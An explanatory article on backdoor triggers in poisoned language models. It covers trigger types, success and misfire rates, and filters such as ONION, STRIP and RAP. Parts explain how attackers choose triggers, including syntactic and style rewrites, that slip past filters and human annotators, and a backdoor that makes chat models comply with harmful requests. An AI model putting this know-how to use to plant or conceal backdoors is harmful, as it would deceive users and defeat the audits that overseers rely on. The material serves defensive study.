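# Triggers in language-model poisoning: words, sentence structure, topics and context, and how each can be detected

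## What a trigger is and how it is measured

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns to predict text by training on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of example questions and answers. Much of this data comes from the open web, paid contributors or public repositories, and an outsider can sometimes slip harmful examples into it.

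An attacker can use poisoning to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition holds. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. A well-made backdoored model behaves like an ordinary one on all other input, so a good score on an ordinary test is no evidence that the model is clean. The attacker's main decision is the choice of trigger, which determines who can set off the payload, how often it will go off by accident, and what traces a defender might find.

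### One backdoor from training data to released model

In *Gaperon*, Godey and colleagues (2025) deliberately planted a backdoor with a harmless payload. Gaperon is a suite of open French-English language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on two to four trillion tokens. Some of the training texts begin in natural English, then contain a fixed sequence of three Latin words, and continue in French. A second Latin sequence does the same for German. The team took 25,600 such texts for each language from a dataset supplied by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and scattered them through the training data so that each model was trained on each text once. Roughly one in every two to four million training tokens was part of a trigger.

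After training, the team took 1,000 documents from a newer release of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text, and checked whether the models changed language when a document contained the trigger. With the French trigger, the smallest model switched in 91.2% of cases, the middle one in 98.9% and the largest in 99.3%. The German figures were about the same. The team then published the models with the backdoor in them, and a user who never types the Latin words is unlikely to notice it.

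The example is useful because its payload is trivial and unusually easy to measure. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of the same models, points out that researchers know the trigger, can measure the payload with automatic language identification, and release nothing harmful.

### The trigger as a yes-or-no test

Let x be everything the model receives: the user's message, any standing instructions from the developer, and the earlier conversation. The trigger is a test T(x) that equals 1 if x meets the condition and 0 if it does not. A backdoor is a rule that makes the model produce the payload when T(x) = 1 and answer as a clean model would otherwise.

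Nobody writes this rule into the model. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, express the training step as a search for the parameters θ that minimise

Σ L(f(x; θ), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(f(x\*; θ), y\_t) over the poisoned examples.

Here f is the model and L is the loss, a penalty for giving the wrong output. The first sum trains the model to give the correct answer y on clean text. The second trains it to give the payload y\_t on text x\* that contains the trigger. T does not appear in the formula, so the model has to learn the condition from the contrast between the two sets of examples. The condition it learns can be wider or narrower than the attacker intended.

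Attackers can use a trigger that never appears in the training data. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. For some of these models, the poisoned examples mentioned "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" or "Commander-in-Chief Biden", but the trigger at test time was "Joe Biden". That string never occurred in the training data, so a defender who searched for the exact trigger would find nothing. Such a backdoor depends on the model having learned to recognize the person rather than specific wording.

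T(x) covers most, but not all, of what the literature counts as a trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists some less obvious cases from earlier work, including short strings spread over several turns of a conversation and the act of fine-tuning the model. The strings fit the definition because x includes the conversation. Fine-tuning falls outside it because it is an event in the model's history, which no test on the input would detect.

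Five kinds of condition account for nearly all published work:

- A lexical trigger is a fixed character, word, phrase or sentence, such as Gaperon's Latin sequence or the single token "pls" in *ToxScreen*.
- A syntactic trigger is a grammatical structure, for example an opening subordinate clause, whatever words fill it.
- A style trigger is a manner of writing, such as biblical prose or youth slang.
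- A semantic trigger is a meaning, such as a topic or a named person, however the user words it.
- A context trigger is a condition on the situation, such as the date, the user, the earlier conversation or the input's length; in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) one trigger is a location field in the model's instructions that reads "Reykjavik".

Authors use these names differently enough to cause misreadings. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) uses "syntactic" for triggers made of specific rare tokens, which are lexical in the list above and have nothing to do with grammar. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) groups topics, writing styles and sentence structures together as "triggerless" attacks, although these attacks do have triggers that aren't fixed strings. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) separates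 "explicit" triggers (characters and sentences) from "implicit" ones (style and syntax).

Naming is least consistent for triggers made of several ordinary words that must all occur in the input. Das and colleagues class this design as syntactic and Chen and colleagues call it "multi-trigger", while *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes its combinations of one to five keywords as "semantic". By the definitions above, these combinations are lexical, because a simple word search would find them. A claim that a defence "works on semantic triggers" therefore means little until the reader has checked which triggers were planted.

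### Who supplies the trigger

Some triggers need the attacker, or an accomplice, to be present when the model is in use. For example, a person who knows Gaperon's Latin sequence can type it or place it in a document that the model will read, but hardly anyone else ever will. Other triggers occur in the victim's own input, without anyone inserting them. In one family of *ToxScreen* models, the payload is a negative tone about a famous individual, and the only trigger is a conversation about that individual. A user who asks about a company's factories gets an answer that disparages its owner. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same possibility as controlling the model without changing the input.

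The kind of trigger does not fully determine who supplies it. If a lexical trigger is a common word, many victims will include it in their own prompts. A date or location may come from neither the attacker nor the victim, since the software around the model often fills in those fields.

An attacker who supplies the trigger can make it as rare as they like, but they have to get an odd piece of text past any filters in front of the model. A trigger supplied by the victim appears in ordinary prompts, so a filter has nothing odd to catch. But it has to occur in normal use to reach a victim, so a tester has some chance of encountering it too.

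### Four rates

Most results on backdoors come down to four numbers:

- attack success rate (ASR): the share of inputs with T(x) = 1 on which the payload appears;
- false trigger rate: the share of inputs with T(x) = 0 on which the payload appears;
- poison rate: the share of the training data that is poisoned;
- prevalence: the share of ordinary inputs for which T(x) = 1.

The first of these is the oldest and most widely reported. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019), a study of an earlier type of neural network, measured it as it is measured today, using 300 triggered texts for each trigger sentence and averaging over five runs. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gives the same ratio.

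The attack success rate (ASR) can still be misleading. If a backdoor forces a review classifier to answer "negative", a triggered review that was already negative doesn't show that the backdoor worked. Cheng and colleagues therefore define the ASR for classifiers over texts that did not already belong to the target class. Rewriting a text to carry a trigger can also confuse a model that nobody has poisoned. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that the backdoor was not the main cause of the high success rates reported for style and syntactic triggers. They proposed reporting the difference in ASR between the poisoned model and a clean one. This requires a clean control, which is a model trained in the same way but without the poisoned examples. Hughes and colleagues trained one for every configuration in their benchmark.

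The false trigger rate measures how closely the condition the model learned matches the one the attacker intended. It matters most for triggers with several parts, because the model may react to one part alone. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) scatters its trigger words over different parts of the prompt and reports the false trigger rate alongside the attack success rate (ASR).

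Poison rates are hard to compare across studies. Most authors report the share of examples that are poisoned. Hughes and colleagues varied the rate between 1% and 10% of the fine-tuning examples. Das and colleagues note that most earlier work stayed at 5% or below because it assumed the attacker was an outsider who must avoid notice, a limit that does not apply to a dishonest model builder. The Gaperon figure is a share of tokens in a much larger body of text, so it cannot be compared directly with these rates.

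Prevalence gets the least attention of the four, although anyone can estimate it by counting. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, counted how many rounds of English conversation contain a given word. In WildChat, a collection of chats with real users, "python" occurs in nearly 4% of rounds, "penguin" in about 0.09% (one in 1,100) and "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, in about 0.004% (one in 24,000). Prevalence depends on the population as well as the word: "dormant" is almost ten times as common in WildChat as in ChatAlpaca, another set of conversations they counted. A trigger that is rare in a developer's test prompts may therefore be fairly common in the prompts users later send.

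### Where a defender can look

A backdoor can leave evidence in the training data, in the incoming text, in the model's internals and in its outputs.

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples by looking for words, phrases or grammatical patterns that appear with one particular answer more often than expected by chance. The defender can then remove the suspect examples and train the model again. Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender does not have the data, because the attacker may have deleted it or because the auditor has only a downloaded model.

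Filters can inspect incoming text while the model is in use. One method that Liu and colleagues describe, ONION, looks for words that make a sentence less predictable to a language model, as an inserted rare word does. Another, STRIP, alters the input heavily and treats an unchanged answer as a warning sign. A filter's false acceptance rate is the share of triggered texts it lets through, and its false rejection rate is the share of normal texts it blocks. Whether a false rejection rate is tolerable depends on how common triggered inputs are. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a filter with a false rejection rate of 1% will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each triggered input.

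The model's internals are its parameters and its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes an input. CROW, one of two defences that Das and colleagues tested, relies on the observation that activations change smoothly from layer to layer on clean inputs and fluctuate on triggered ones. But a check of the activations can miss a trigger if it looks for the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model with probes, simple classifiers that identify a text's language from the activations. On triggered text, the probes still classified the language as English through the middle and late layers, although the model was about to write French.

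The backdoor runs largely on parts of the model that it needs anyway, so there is no separate backdoor component to find. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, identified the ten attention heads (units that carry information between positions in the text) most involved with the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Based on the overlap they report, the two groups share between three and six heads.

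The last place to look is the model's outputs. CleanGen, the other defence in the same experiments, compares the suspect model's word probabilities with those of a trusted reference model and replaces words that the suspect model favours far more strongly than the reference does. A tester without a reference model can still give the suspect model many prompts and read the answers.

### How far random testing gets

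Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from ordinary use, and the trigger has prevalence p. Each prompt lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Prevalence p | Chance that 10,000 prompts contain the trigger | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1% | about 3 million |
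| 1 in 24,000 ("petrichor" in WildChat) | about 34% | about 71,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | about 3,000 |

A test of ten thousand prompts is reasonably large, but it is very unlikely to include the rarest trigger in the table. Gaperon's sequence of three Latin words is presumably even rarer. The test is much more likely to include a trigger that victims supply themselves, such as a mention of a well-known politician, though that may not be enough to detect the poisoning.

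The payload does not appear on every triggered input, so the chance of seeing it depends on p × ASR rather than p alone, though this makes little difference at the success rates above. Misfires can matter far more. With a prevalence of one in a million and a false trigger rate of one in 10,000, the payload appears about a hundred times as often without the trigger as with it. The same 10,000 prompts then have a 63% chance of producing at least one misfire, so a tester may discover the backdoor without ever using the trigger.

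All this assumes that the tester recognises the payload on sight. A hostile tone about one person is harder to recognise than a switch into French, and Hughes and colleagues needed a second language model as a judge to score it. For example, a clean model might sound negative in 5% of its answers, while a poisoned one is also negative every time it answers about a topic with a prevalence of one in 1,000. Among 10,000 random prompts, about ten would touch the topic, raising the count of negative answers from around 500 to around 510. Chance alone moves that count by about 22 in either direction (one standard deviation), so the total would not reveal the trigger even though the test contained it about ten times. If the tester instead put 200 questions on that topic to the model and to a clean control, the model would give roughly 200 negative answers and the control 10, but the tester would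 have to suspect the topic first.

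## Fixed words and sentences, 2017–2021

Research on backdoors in neural networks began with images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered users who pay someone else to train a model, or who download a trained one and adapt it. They built a classifier for handwritten digits that did as well as the best models on the user's test images but misread any digit the attacker had marked. The mark, or trigger, could be as small as one white pixel in the lower right corner. They also built a classifier for American road signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the sign carried a trigger.

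An attacker can hide a pixel in an unimportant corner of an image, but text has no equivalent place. Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) point out in *BadNL* that words are discrete, so an attacker can't add a faint pattern to them as to a picture, and that a tiny edit can reverse the meaning, as when one extra letter turns "not" into "knot". The first attacks on text therefore inserted something plainly visible, either a neutral sentence or a meaningless string.

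### A sentence in a film review

In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM) to sort IMDB film reviews into positive and negative. An LSTM is an older type of model that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory of it. Dai and Chen altered between 50 and 500 negative reviews among the 10,000 used for training, inserting a fixed sentence at a random point in each and changing its label to positive. The shortest of the paper's three trigger sentences was "I watched this 3D movie", and the two longer ones added details about friends, a cinema and last Friday.

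The attack success rate (ASR) rose with both the poison rate and the length of the sentence:

| Poison rate | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (50 reviews) | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 1% (100 reviews) | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 2% (200 reviews) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 5% (500 reviews) | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Sentence length mattered mainly when few reviews were poisoned. A longer sentence presumably contains more distinctive phrases for the model to learn. The clean control model classified 84.5% of ordinary test reviews correctly, and every poisoned model came within about one percentage point of that.

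### Rare tokens that survive fine-tuning

Dai and Chen poisoned the data used to train the final model. By 2020, most developers no longer trained a classifier from scratch but downloaded a general model such as BERT, which Google had released in 2018, and fine-tuned it on their own examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it might erase a backdoor already in the downloaded model.

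Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) showed in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that fine-tuning on clean data often does not remove a backdoor. Their triggers were five meaningless strings ("cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb"), each of which appears fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books. They planted the backdoor in BERT using data in which half the examples carried triggers, then fine-tuned the model on clean data as an unsuspecting victim would. They tested the attack on sentiment classification and on detecting toxic posts and spam. In some runs the attacker knew the victim's dataset, and in others had only a different dataset for a similar task.

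Their strongest method gave the following results. The percentages count only texts that did not already belong to the target class.

| Task | Clean control | Victim's dataset known | Only a similar dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 4.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity | 7.3% | 100% | 97–100% |
| Spam | 0.4% | 58% | 61% |

Spam filters were harder to attack. Kurita and colleagues suggest this is because spam emails contain strong signs of spam, repeated so often that a few odd strings can't outweigh them. When the attacker had only a similar dataset, the filter's score on ordinary email also fell from 99 to 69 out of 100, which the victim would surely notice.

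The backdoor survives fine-tuning because the victim's data hardly ever contains the trigger "cf". A model represents each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts mostly when the token occurs in the data, so fine-tuning leaves the embedding of "cf" almost untouched. Kurita and colleagues exploited this by giving the trigger strings embeddings typical of words such as "great". They also penalised changes to the other parameters that the victim's fine-tuning was likely to undo.

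Fine-tuning with larger training steps and fewer examples per step weakened the backdoor. For sentiment, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to between 50% and 63%, while ordinary accuracy dropped by one or two points. For toxicity, the success rate stayed above 80%. Fine-tuning a suspect model this way gives some protection, but not enough to rely on.

### Why a rare token works so well

A model learns a trigger from the difference between poisoned and clean examples, and this difference is clearest when the trigger is a rare token. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and 6,000 of them, split the same way, contain the word "film". An attacker adds 100 poisoned reviews labelled positive. If the trigger is "film", 3,100 of the 6,100 reviews containing it are now positive. The share has risen only from 50% to 50.8%, so the word barely helps the model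 predict the label. If the same number of poisoned reviews instead use "cf", which appears in no clean review, every review containing the trigger is positive, which makes it a reliable clue to the label.

Rarity also keeps the trigger's prevalence low, since a meaningless string should appear in ordinary text even less often than a word like "petrichor". Kurita and colleagues give both reasons for avoiding a common word like "the". It would set off the payload on unrelated texts, making the attack easy to detect, and fine-tuning would overwrite what the model had learned about the word.

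A trigger can be made of ordinary words if their combination is unusual. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a small open language model that answers questions about capital cities. When the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever capital the user suggests. Without the phrase, it usually gives the right capital even if the user suggests a wrong one, and it answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it did before the poisoning. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, backdoors triggered by one ordinary keyword misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 general queries, depending on the model. Requiring a second keyword cut this to 0.2% or 0.3%.

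A company's name can also be the trigger. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, and their sentiment classifier then rated every negative test sentence containing one of these names as positive. Such names are rare enough in film reviews for the classifier to learn them easily as triggers, but they are common in business news, where the same backdoor would activate very often. An attacker who wants to flatter the company might intend this.

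### Characters, words and sentences in *BadNL*

Chen and colleagues compared triggers of different sizes, using LSTM and BERT classifiers on three sets of reviews, and an English-to-German translation model. In their example, a review sentence ends in "many of its ideas". A character trigger misspells the last word as "ideal", a word trigger replaces it with "first", and a sentence trigger replaces it with "practice makes perfect". With 3% of the training examples poisoned, the character trigger reached an ASR of 98.9% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film review sentences with five grades of sentiment.

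Each option also had a less conspicuous variant. For characters, the team inserted codes that are invisible on screen. A reader sees the word "ideas" unchanged, but the model treats it as an unknown word. This variant reached between 99.3% and 100% on the three sets of reviews. People reading the text will miss the codes, but software can easily find and remove them because they are rare in ordinary prose. Other variants replaced a word with a near-synonym chosen to suit each text, or changed the tense of the verb. The trigger is then not one fixed string, so a search for unusual words is much less likely to find it.

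*BadNL* recommends avoiding low-frequency words because people notice them. However, "cf" was chosen because a rare token gives the model a clean signal. Tokens that rare usually stand out in a sentence, and later defences exploited this.

### ONION deletes one word at a time

*Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) introduced a method for defenders who have the training data. It measures how much individual words change the LSTM's internal state, uses this to identify likely trigger words, and removes the training examples that contain them. It needs no separate set of trusted data. Defenders who have only the finished model have to inspect incoming texts instead, and ONION was an early filter that did this.

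ONION relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the n words of the text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A perplexity of 22 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 22 equally likely words at each step. Lower values mean more predictable text.

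*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a language model separate from the suspect classifier to compute the perplexity p₀ of the full text. It then deletes one word at a time, computes the perplexity again, and restores the word before deleting the next. The suspicion score of word i is fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. A high score means that the text reads much better without the word. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier.

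Take the sentence "The film cf was dull". Suppose the language model gives its five words probabilities of 1/10, 1/50, 1/1,000,000, 1/20 and 1/100. These are invented numbers, but the tiny one for "cf" is the important part. Their product is 10⁻¹², so the perplexity is 10^(12/5), or about 251. With similar invented probabilities for the shortened sentences, the scores are:

| Deleted word | Remaining text | Perplexity | Suspicion score |
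|---|---|---|---|
| The | film cf was dull | 1,414 | −1,163 |
| film | The cf was dull | 376 | −125 |
| cf | The film was dull | 22 | +229 |
| was | The film cf dull | 1,257 | −1,006 |
| dull | The film cf was | 316 | −65 |

Only deleting "cf" makes the sentence more predictable, so ONION removes it. The classifier then receives "The film was dull" and labels it negative.

ONION needs no knowledge of the trigger and no access to the suspect model's parameters. The language model it uses can be small; the tests in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. But ONION assumes that the trigger is made of separate, out-of-place words, so that removing one improves the text. The trigger "I watched this 3D movie" violates this assumption because each word fits its neighbours, and deleting one usually makes the sentence worse. Qi and colleagues tested ONION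 against five attacks and presented it as able to handle every kind of textual backdoor attack, which was too optimistic. Yang and colleagues, whose own filter came a year later, list its failure on long trigger sentences. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) reports poor results on grammatical triggers, which attackers developed partly because they contain no odd word.

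ONION also struggles with long texts. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that it could not defend a classifier of IMDB reviews at all. The averaging in the formula probably explains part of this. In a ten-word text with a perplexity of 50, inserting a word with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity to about 123. In a 200-word text with the same initial perplexity, the same insertion raises it to only about 52.5, a change that an ordinary typing error or surname could easily match. ONION also has to run the language model 200 times on the longer text, once for each deleted word. In the paper's experiments, ONION took about 1.5 seconds per text on average, roughly three times as long as the rival method.

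### STRIP and RAP disturb the input

A trigger that reads naturally may still be detectable because it has to overrule the rest of the text. Replacing half the words of an ordinary negative review may well change the classifier's answer, but the answer should stay the same if the review contains a working trigger that survives the changes.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced this test for images. The method overlays various other pictures on the incoming one, has the model classify each mixture, and measures the randomness of the answers by their entropy, −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, where qᵢ is the share of mixtures that get answer i. If 100 mixtures get one answer 60 times and another 40 times, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If all 100 get the same answer, the entropy is zero, and such a low value counts as a warning. For text, a defender can replace words instead of overlaying pictures.

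STRIP makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like, so it can be used against a fluent sentence as well as against "cf". It does assume that the trigger forces the same answer whatever text surrounds it, and that the trigger stays intact when words in the text are randomly replaced. Replacement will often break up a fifteen-word sentence, and detection then depends on whether the remaining pieces still force the answer. STRIP also has to run the model many times for every text.

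Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, reduced the disturbance to one added word and the computation to two runs of the model. They explained that triggers are robust because of how they are trained. An attacker wants the trigger to produce the target label in any text, so the poisoned examples pair it with many different texts, including ones that clearly belong to another class. This trains the model to ignore everything else. In one experiment, they added "cf" to several kinds of text and gave them to a backdoored classifier of Amazon reviews. The ASR was 99.99% in real reviews, 99.84% in sentences from Wikipedia and 99.56% in strings of random words.

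RAP protects one label at a time, such as "not spam", which the defender expects an attacker to want. Let p(x) be the probability the model gives to that label for text x, let r be the added word, and let Δ = p(x) − p(x + r) be the drop in probability when r is added. The defender picks a rare word as r and adjusts its embedding, leaving all other parameters alone, to minimise the average over clean examples of

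[c\_low − Δ]⁺ + [Δ − c\_up]⁺,

where [z]⁺ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The penalty is zero when the drop lies between c\_low and c\_up. The lower bound makes r strong enough to weaken the model's confidence in clean texts by a visible amount, for instance 0.1. The upper bound keeps it from becoming so strong that it would overpower a trigger too.

The defender then measures Δ on a set of clean examples and chooses a threshold that only a small share of them fall below. That share is the false rejection rate the defender will accept. When the model assigns a new text to the protected label, RAP adds r at the beginning and runs the model again. Suppose the probability of "not spam" falls from 0.95 to 0.80 for one email and from 0.999 to 0.998 for another. With a threshold of 0.1, RAP accepts the first email, whose probability fell by 0.15, and rejects the second, whose probability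 fell by only 0.001. In its tests, *Expose Backdoors on the Way* used "cf" as r, a word that earlier attacks had used as a trigger.

Yang and colleagues report better detection than earlier filters on five datasets. Their method needs access to the model's parameters, a small set of clean examples and a correct guess about which label to protect. Like STRIP, it relies mainly on the assumption that the trigger works in any surroundings. That was true of nearly all fixed triggers of the period, but it needn't hold for a backdoor that also depends on the topic or on earlier turns in a conversation. Both filters were designed for classifiers. A chatbot has no short list of labels, and its wording changes whenever the prompt does, so a defender would first have to decide what counts as the same answer.

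### Fragments and substitutes

Most of these experiments tested whether the payload appeared with the trigger and disappeared without it, but few tested part of the trigger. In 2021 the RAP team published a second paper, *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, which found that a fragment of a trigger sentence can be enough to set off the backdoor. Dai and Chen's attack suggests why. A common fragment such as "I watched this" also occurs in many clean reviews, so the model learns that it is a weak predictor of the label. A more distinctive fragment, such as "3D movie with my friends", appears almost only with the false label, so little in the training data teaches the model to require the rest of the sentence. A genuine reviewer who wrote those words could then set off the backdoor by accident. *Rethinking Stealthiness* proposed measuring how often this happens by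 giving the model texts with incomplete triggers. Because these texts are chosen deliberately, the measured false trigger rate will normally be higher than the rate in ordinary use.

Large language models show the same imprecision. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted three backdoors in each of two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The payload was compliance with harmful requests that the models are supposed to refuse. The team then cut the trigger phrases into pieces and added the pieces to 50 test requests. A selection of the results:

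| Added text | Llama-2 complied | Qwen2.5 complied |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (planted trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| Bad | 34% | 26% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Discussing OpenAI (planted trigger) | 66% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 44% |
| Current year: 2024 (planted trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

With 50 requests per figure, the standard error is up to 7 percentage points, so "OpenAI" worked about as well as the full phrase in both models. The lower figures are harder to interpret because training a model on harmful requests can weaken its refusals in general, and the comparison includes neither the same requests without a trigger nor a clean control. Some of Llama-2's 32% for "gic" may therefore be unrelated to the trigger. But Qwen2.5's 6% for "gic" suggests that this model rarely complied without a trigger, so its 26% for "Bad" probably reflects the backdoor.

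Li and colleagues also used an automatic search to find substitute strings, most of them gibberish that did not resemble the planted phrases. Across five models and 712 harmful requests, the substitutes worked about as well as the originals, with average success rates within three points for each model. That alone does not prove that the substitutes activate the backdoor, because such searches can also find strings that make an unpoisoned model comply. The team found stronger evidence by weakening the neurons (single units within the model) that responded unusually strongly to the substitutes, about 0.1% of the total. Average compliance fell from 65% to about 3%, while the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. The planted and substitute triggers probably work through the same neurons, although compliance would fall similarly if the models had regained a general tendency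 to refuse.

### Why imprecision helps the defender

An attacker wants a trigger condition so narrow that nobody else will ever meet it. If the model learns a broader condition, the backdoor is easier to find, whether by accident or through a deliberate search.

No reviewer is likely to type a fifteen-word trigger sentence word for word by accident, but a shorter phrase could still cause errors. If one review in 1,000 contains "with my friends", and this phrase alone activates the backdoor 20% of the time, then about ten of 10,000 ordinary reviews will contain the phrase and about two will get the wrong label because of it. Two wrong labels wouldn't stand out in a classifier that is wrong 15% of the time, but two sudden changes of language would if that were the payload.

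A deliberate search benefits much more when part of the trigger can activate the backdoor. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are 900 million possible two-word phrases, far too many to test one by one. If one of the two words activates the backdoor by itself 20% of the time, the tester can try single words instead. Testing each word with twenty prompts takes 600,000 prompts, and the chance that the right word produces the payload at least once is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. In Li and colleagues' experiments, approximate triggers were also good enough to locate the neurons involved and disable the original trigger, so the defender doesn't have to recover the attacker's exact phrase.

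Attackers can narrow the condition again by requiring several keywords, or by including training examples in which a fragment appears with the correct answer, as the RAP team's second paper demonstrated. This takes extra poisoned data, and attackers must anticipate which fragments would activate the backdoor on their own.

However, a defender who knows the planted phrase may not stop an imprecise trigger by blocking that phrase. A filter for "Discussing OpenAI" would let "OpenAI" through, and that word alone worked about as well as the full phrase on both chat models above.

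## Sentence structure and writing style, 2021–2022

ONION works because an inserted word does not fit its sentence. In 2021, researchers who had worked on ONION helped develop attacks that avoid this clue by rewriting the whole sentence instead of inserting words. The trigger is the sentence's grammar or style, so every word in it can be ordinary.

### A clause moved to the front

A parser is a program that divides a sentence into nested grammatical phrases. The largest pieces of "I like apples." are the noun phrase (NP) "I", the verb phrase (VP) "like apples" and the full stop. A complete analysis also labels each word. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) kept only the top two levels, which they call a syntactic template. The template of "I like apples." is S(NP)(VP)(.), where S stands for the sentence. "The film ends badly." has the same template.

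Their trigger was the template S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.), in which SBAR is a subordinate clause. A sentence about a film shows the change:

- Before: "It doesn't matter that the film is less than 90 minutes."
- After: "That the film is less than 90 minutes, it doesn't matter."

The second version opens with the subordinate clause, followed by a comma, the noun phrase "it" and the verb phrase "doesn't matter". The words are the same, so a search for suspicious words finds none. Most of the paper's other examples open with "when", "if", "as" or "because".

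The team used paraphrasing software to rewrite part of the training data into this template and gave the rewritten texts the attacker's label. They tested the attack on three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film review sentences (SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank), detecting offensive posts (OLID) and classifying news articles by topic (AG's News). The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on BERT without a filter and then with ONION filtering the input.

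| Dataset | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Syntactic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% → 40% | 100% → 81% | 98% → 98% |
| OLID | 100% → 53% | 100% → 59% | 99% → 99% |
| AG's News | 100% → 52% | 100% → 37% | 99.9% → 98% |

ONION has little effect on the syntactic trigger because a sentence usually keeps its structure after losing one word. Fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoor either. The ASR was still 92% on SST-2 and 99% or more on the other two datasets, although these models had been trained with a higher poison rate.

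People did no better than ONION. The team mixed 40 poisoned sentences with 160 normal ones and asked annotators which ones a machine had altered. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned sentences found with the share of flagged sentences that were poisoned. Annotators scored 87 out of 100 when the trigger was an inserted sentence, 73 when it was inserted words and 10 when it was syntactic.

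The attack needed a lot of poisoned data. The poison rate was 20% for most models and 30% for those that later went through clean fine-tuning, while Dai and Chen's film-review backdoor exceeded 96% ASR with a poison rate of 2%. The team chose its rates to make the ASR as high as possible, so a smaller share might also have worked. At 20%, about 1,400 of the 6,920 training sentences in SST-2 open with a subordinate clause and are labelled "positive". A defender who has the data and counts opening words separately for each label would probably notice the pattern.

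### Grammar or the habits of the software

Qi and colleagues tried six templates as triggers on SST-2. The one they chose occurs in only 0.01% of the clean training sentences and had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.9%. The most common template, S(NP)(VP)(.), occurs in 32% of those sentences and still had an ASR of 88.9%, so the model may have learned something other than the template.

That second figure is odd, because a model that had learned to answer "positive" whenever it saw the common template would have misread most ordinary negative sentences with that structure. In a test set that is half negative, this would lower accuracy by about 14 percentage points (0.5 × 0.32 × 0.89), but accuracy was only 3.7 points lower than with the rare template. Something besides the structure must have distinguished the poisoned sentences, presumably patterns in the software's output, such as frequently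 used words and simplified phrasing.

Much of the later evidence on syntactic triggers comes from the same software and template. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) both use them as a test attack. A defence that passes this test may depend on features of that program's output, and might do worse against an attacker who restructures sentences by hand.

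### What a model learns from style

In *Mind the Style of Text!*, published later in 2021, Qi, Chen and colleagues used writing style as the trigger. They define style as common patterns of word choice and sentence construction that do not depend on meaning. Their software could imitate Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets. In one biblical rewrite, "a stunning lyrical work" became "a mighty work of the lord".

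In a clean set of film reviews, the writer's opinion predicts the label, and biblical prose is rare. The attacker adds reviews in biblical prose and labels them all "positive", whatever opinion they express. These added reviews share a style, and their opinions no longer explain their labels. No single word has to appear in all of them, so the model has to combine many weak signs to recognize the style.

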